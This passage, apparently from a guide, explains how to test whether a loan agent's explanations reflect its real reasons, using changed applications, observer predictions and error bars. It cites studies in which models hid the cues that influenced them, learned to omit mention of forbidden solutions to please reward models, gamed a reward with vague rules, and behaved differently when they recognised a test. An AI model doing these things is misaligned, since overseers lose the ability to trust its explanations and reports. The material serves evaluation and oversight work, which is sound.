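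|---|---|---|
| Output of explanation tools, shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Drafted from the same tools, without checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft reviewed by the model that wrote it | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Draft tested by experiment (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Testing the claims more than doubled the score, but asking the model to reflect on its draft made almost no difference. Adding "check your explanation carefully" to the loan agent's instructions is therefore unlikely to help much. More than half of the predictions were still wrong with FAX, which used about two and a half times as many tokens as the version without checks.

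The comparison may favour FAX somewhat, because FAX tests its claims by editing the game and the scoring method does the same. The predictions also come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and score informativeness separately. FAX did as well on that measure as the version without checks.

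FAX counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. This rule fails when two reasons are each sufficient for the action. In the loan case, a tester following it would lower the ratio to 30%, find that the agent still declines because of the missed payments, and delete a true reason from the explanation. Until the tester has also removed the missed payments, a better label for the claim would be "not necessary in this case".

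Kim and colleagues also tried familiar tabular datasets, including one on diabetes that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used. There, a language model with no tools, relying on general knowledge, scored 0.74, slightly ahead of FAX at 0.70. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models under test, the general-knowledge score fell and FAX's did not. A high score on a familiar task may therefore show only that the model behaves as anyone would expect. NSG reduces this problem by subtracting what an observer can predict without the explanation. Someone testing a loan agent can reduce it further by including applications on which the agent departs from the policy.

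### Searching for causes automatically

All of these tests need someone to decide which facts to change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do it. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model many real prompts and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model then judges how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

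In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was describing a short function and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a lender could afford to run one on every recommendation that an officer overturns.

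Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as the truth rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are likely to be partly wrong or incomplete. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift is 15 points or less. They discard anything in between. These thresholds are sensible for building a clean dataset, but a loan tester can't discard a factor that changes 30% of recommendations.

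They then used the results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An observer had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after the researchers changed the observer and tried to improve how it used them. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool reported a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. For now, even a developer who can see inside the loan agent's network would learn more about the debt ratio's effect by changing the ratio and running the case again than by using these tools.

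The same data can train a model to predict how edits would affect its own answers. Two models improved substantially with this training, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of the self-knowledge that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports. When they trained two small models on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other as accurately as it predicted itself.

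*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different result with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers trained it to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, partly on data made with CHIVE's method. On tests such as detecting flattery and cheating, it scored 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. Two larger models with the same training data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The two studies used models of different sizes and different prediction tasks, so it remains unsettled whether training can give a model useful self-knowledge.

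A lender that can resubmit the application with changes doesn't need the agent to predict the result. An auditor examining a refusal from two years ago may be unable to do this, because the vendor may have retired the model that made the decision. To prepare for such an audit, the lender can run the changed copies while the model is still available and store the results with the original decision.

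## Running the whole test and reading the result

Changed copies of an application give the best evidence of the loan agent's reasons, but testing with them takes the most work. A test with 1,000 pairs of applications needs up to 2,000 runs of the agent and, with five observers, 10,000 predictions. It makes sense to run the easier checks first, so that observers don't make predictions from explanations that are blank or describe the wrong applicant.

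### Four checks in order of cost

The table sets out a full test for the loan agent. The numbers are invented, and a lender would have to justify its own.

| Check | Cases | Pass rule | Who sets the rule | What a failure calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Every recommendation, in testing and in live use | The officer's screen shows an explanation that isn't empty. | Developers | Hold the recommendation and fix the software. |
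| Claims against records | 300 sampled applications | No claim contradicts the record. | Compliance team | Stop the release and find the step where the error entered. |
| Ratings | 40 explanations and 20 control items | Raters reject at least 8 of the 10 controls of each kind and accept at least 34 of the 40 explanations. | Head of lending | If the controls get through, discard the ratings and repeat the study. If the explanations fail, rewrite the agent's instructions. |
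| Changed applications | 1,000 pairs | Explanations improve predictions, and the whole 95% interval for the gain is above 2 points. | Internal auditors | Keep the explanations out of refusal letters and change one fact at a time to find the missing reason. |

The person who sets a rule should write it down before seeing any results, and shouldn't be someone whose work is judged by it. Presence is a reasonable exception, since developers can hardly dispute whether a box is empty.

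The checks run in order of cost, not importance. Only the changed applications test whether the agent gives its real reasons, so good scores on the other checks shouldn't make up for a bad one there. An agent with 100% for presence, 99% for its claims, 90% from the raters and an NSG of 0 would average 72%, even though its explanations don't help anyone predict what it will do.

The tester also has to count the explanations each check removes. If 100 of 1,000 explanations contain a wrong figure and the tester drops them before the prediction test, the gain applies only to the other 900, even though officers will still see all 1,000.

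### Every release or an occasional audit

Suitable tests for every release include the presence check, the comparison of claims with records, and ratings from an LLM judge that has passed its own controls.

Each release also needs a small test with changed applications. Fifty applications would be enough, each with copies that alter the debt ratio, missed payments and time in the job. This test won't measure NSG precisely, but it will reveal a large shift, such as a new version that no longer responds to the debt ratio.

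The human panel and the full 1,000 pairs suit an audit, perhaps once a year. The lender should bring the audit forward if it replaces the underlying model, if it changes its lending policy, or if reviewers start overturning more refusals. Auditors should use applications that the developers haven't seen, because developers who run the same fifty at every release will get to know them and adjust the agent's instructions until those fifty pass.

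### How many pairs the prediction test needs

Suppose an observer predicts the agent's recommendation on 1,000 changed applications, first without the agent's explanations and then with them. The explanations correct 90 wrong predictions and spoil 30 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%:

NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30

Another 1,000 pairs would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts standard statistical methods to estimate how different. Both predictions concern the same pair, so the tester scores each pair +1 if the explanation corrected the prediction, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 if it made no difference. The average score is the gain, 0.06, and its standard error is:

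SE = √((0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0108

The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0108, or about 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. The tester needs the numbers of corrected and spoiled predictions to calculate this, not just the two accuracies. Treating 80% and 86% as results from unrelated sets of applications would give a wider interval, from 2.7 to 9.3 points.

With the same rates on 100 pairs, the explanations correct 9 predictions and spoil 3. NSG is still 0.30, but the interval for the gain now runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points. That includes zero, so the explanations may not help at all. A vendor could truthfully advertise an NSG of 0.30 after either test, so a buyer should ask for the number of pairs. If these are the true rates, the tester needs about 250 pairs for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

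NSG needs its own interval because the accuracy without explanations is also an estimate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses bootstrapping for this. Software draws 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times. Here, the middle 95% of the scores would run from about 0.20 to 0.38. The interval gets much wider if observers can already predict nearly everything without explanations. At 98% accuracy, a gain of one percentage point gives an NSG of 0.50.

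These calculations assume, often wrongly, that the pairs are independent. A tester might take 200 applications and make five changed copies of each. One misleading explanation can spoil all five predictions, so the test provides less information than 1,000 separate applications would. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for related cases. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error, while on another it was only 10% larger. If the standard error tripled in the loan example, the interval would run from −0.3 to 12.3 points and the agent would fail. Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

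Running each application several times also reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Running four times as many independent applications once each would take the same number of runs and cut the variance to a quarter, so a lender with plenty of past applications would gain more by adding applications than by repeating them. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. The loan agent would then behave differently in the test than it does at work.

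### When no misleading explanation turns up

An average gain can hide a few explanations that badly mislead people, so the tester should also count those. Finding no misleading explanations among 20 is only weak evidence that they are rare, because 20 is a small sample.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest rate that is still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence:

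upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 13.9% for 20 cases and 4.9% for 60. A lender that sends 10,000 refusals a month could therefore find nothing wrong in 60 explanations and still mislead nearly 500 applicants each month. To bring the limit below 1%, the tester needs 299 cases without a failure. For samples above 30, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

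A small test can easily miss the problem. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. An agent with that rate would complete a 20-case test with no failures about one time in five. With 60 cases, the chance drops below 1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the tester's method catches only 80% of misleading explanations, finding none in 60 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%, rather than 5%. If the tester changed only the debt ratio, the test was unlikely to expose an explanation that left out the eight months in the job.

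### Training a model to explain itself

A developer who can score explanations automatically can also use the score to train the model. In a summary of their work on NSG, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a natural next step. Training on the score could improve the loan agent's explanations, but it also makes the score harder to interpret.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might say Jordan wanted to take credit. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned the inserted word when the answer had changed, or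 left it out when the answer hadn't.

The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training cases. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would therefore have earned the reward only half the time.

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means perfect agreement. Training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

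They also tried inserting an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, and reported scores of 0.664 and 0.607. However, the paper gives the same two scores, and the same best score on unfamiliar datasets (0.691), for a different experiment in which the models only had to say whether the insertion had changed their answer. One set may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

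In that other experiment, the models learned to detect which insertions had changed their answers but still didn't mention them when asked to explain themselves. An agent might therefore have usable information about its reasons and leave it out of its explanations unless its training rewards disclosure.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the chain of thought instead of the explanation to the user, using models of up to 235 billion parameters. They added a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and ran the model with and without it. A second model read the chain of thought from the run with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. The researchers then trained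 it towards the successful versions and away from the misleading ones.

Before the training, a monitor reading the chain of thought of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could identify 12% of the answers influenced by planted cues on a set of logic questions. After the training, it could identify 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training didn't stop the model from following cues. In one case, the trained model reasoned that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion. A loan agent trained this way might still approve a loan because the manager wanted it, but the officer would have a better chance of finding out.

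Hase and Potts also trained the model on more ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about something else. This improved predictions by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than from better reasoning text.

### Whether the training carries over

Both methods worked on unfamiliar questions, but much less well on different kinds of influence. The models that Hase and Potts trained also reported cues that weren't in their training. But the monitor's score, which balances missed cues against false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer and only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and ordinary changes.

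Cheah and colleagues found a little transfer in one direction. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on inserted opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Training the loan agent on managers' notes might therefore teach it only to mention those notes. The eight months in the job are an ordinary fact in the file, so the 2-point gain is probably a better guide to how much training would help the agent mention them.

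Training had side effects too. Hase and Potts report that accuracy on the task usually fell by 1 or 2 points. Cheah and colleagues' models wrote shorter explanations, which were less likely to mention something irrelevant but could leave out context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues decided which insertions mattered by testing each model before training, and never updated those labels. Some labels may have become wrong as the model changed, so part of the gain may have come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels.

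### Learning to satisfy the scorer

Some rewards make explanations less faithful. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a Llama model maths problems with solutions and told it not to use the solutions. They then used a reward model, a program that scores responses, to choose the best of 16. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model had access only to the text, so it scored correct answers higher when they didn't mention using the solutions.

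The same thing can happen in training. In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. Training with one reward model increased unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. Training with a different one barely changed the rate, so the damage depends on what the reward model scores highly.

Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the scorer more evidence. They ran each question again without the forbidden information, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the information had influenced it. Training with these additions cut unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task to between 10.7% and 12.3%. It helped much less with the maths problems.

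A lender that rewards its agent for high marks from an LLM judge would repeat the original mistake. The agent would learn to cite the 48% ratio, because the judge would score that higher than the eight months in the job. Rewarding the agent for passing the presence check would be even less useful, since any text passes.

A score based on behaviour is harder to cheat, but it can still be cheated. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model state a rule for how it handled a type of request, then rewarded it when its responses agreed with the rule. In early attempts, the model often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, much as a loan agent might say "I recommend responsible lending." Such a rule agrees with almost anything the model does, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will refuse.

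The researchers prevented this by asking for specific conditions and having several LLM judges with different ethical outlooks interpret each rule. NSG then rose from −0.09 to 0.81 on 400 requests near the boundary between refusing and complying. The training cases also have to include both refusals and compliance, because if the model complies with every request, a vague rule can score as well as a precise one. A lender that trained its agent only on easy approvals would have the same problem.

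Pres and colleagues also trained the model to follow its stated rule. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. A lender might prefer this approach, because an agent that says it applies a 40% limit should apply it. But NSG was −0.29 after this training, so the model's explanations still misled observers about the requests in the prediction test.

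Once a developer has trained an agent on a score, a high score is weaker evidence that the agent explains itself well in general. The lender should ask the vendor what it trained on, then test the agent on something else. If the training used planted notes, the audit should change ordinary facts in the file and use observers or judges that took no part in the training.

### When a result stops applying

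An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports rare signs that models knew they were being evaluated. Hase and Potts found that when they described their test in a Qwen model's instructions, its chain of thought became more informative about the cue, though not nearly as much as after training. An agent that recognises a test might therefore explain itself more openly than it does for a loan officer.

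The tester can make the agent less likely to realize it is being tested by using past applications instead of an applicant called "Test Person" with an income of exactly $3,000. The tester can also search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't prove that the agent was unaware.

A result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Changing the model, the prompt or how the harness supplies the credit file can alter the explanations. The lender should record all three with the result and rerun the release checks after any change.

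A difference between two versions may only be variation between runs. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, notes that one model's results can differ more between two runs than the reported gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the loan tester's method shows a change between two runs of the same version, the method is at fault.

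Failing to find a difference doesn't show that nothing has changed. Suppose the new version's explanations improve predictions by 1 point less than the old version's did, with an interval from 4 points worse to 2 points better. That interval includes both no change and a serious decline. An equivalence test deals with this by fixing the largest acceptable change in advance. If the lender had chosen 3 points, the new version would not pass, because the interval extends to 4 points worse. The lender would need more cases to determine whether the change is within the limit.

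Test cases can also differ from the applications the agent normally handles. Testers have good reason to include many borderline applications, but they then need to correct the overall rate. Suppose 12% of explanations are misleading for borderline applications and 2% for clear ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 7%. If only a tenth of real applications are borderline, the rate in actual use is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3%. The tester should publish the separate rates as well, because explanations matter most for borderline applicants.

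### Wording the result

The report should show what the tester did and how much the result could vary. Miller recommends reporting each score with its standard error and the number of questions, plus the number of clusters if the questions are related. The tester of an agent should also report the agent's version and where the applications came from.

The middle column below follows this advice, using invented results for version 4.2 of the loan agent. The right column overstates the same results.

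| Check | What the result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against records | "We found no contradicted claims in version 4.2's explanations of 300 applications sampled from June. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of its explanations of such applications contain an error that our method would detect." | "The agent's explanations are accurate." |
| Ratings | "Loan officers rated 36 of version 4.2's 40 explanations as useful for checking a recommendation. They rejected 17 of the 20 defective explanations that we had mixed in." | "Loan officers confirmed that the agent gives its real reasons." |
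| Changed applications | "On 1,000 independent pairs of past applications, version 4.2's explanations raised an observer model's accuracy in predicting its recommendations from 80% to 86% (95% interval for the gain: 3.9 to 8.1 points)." | "The agent is transparent." |
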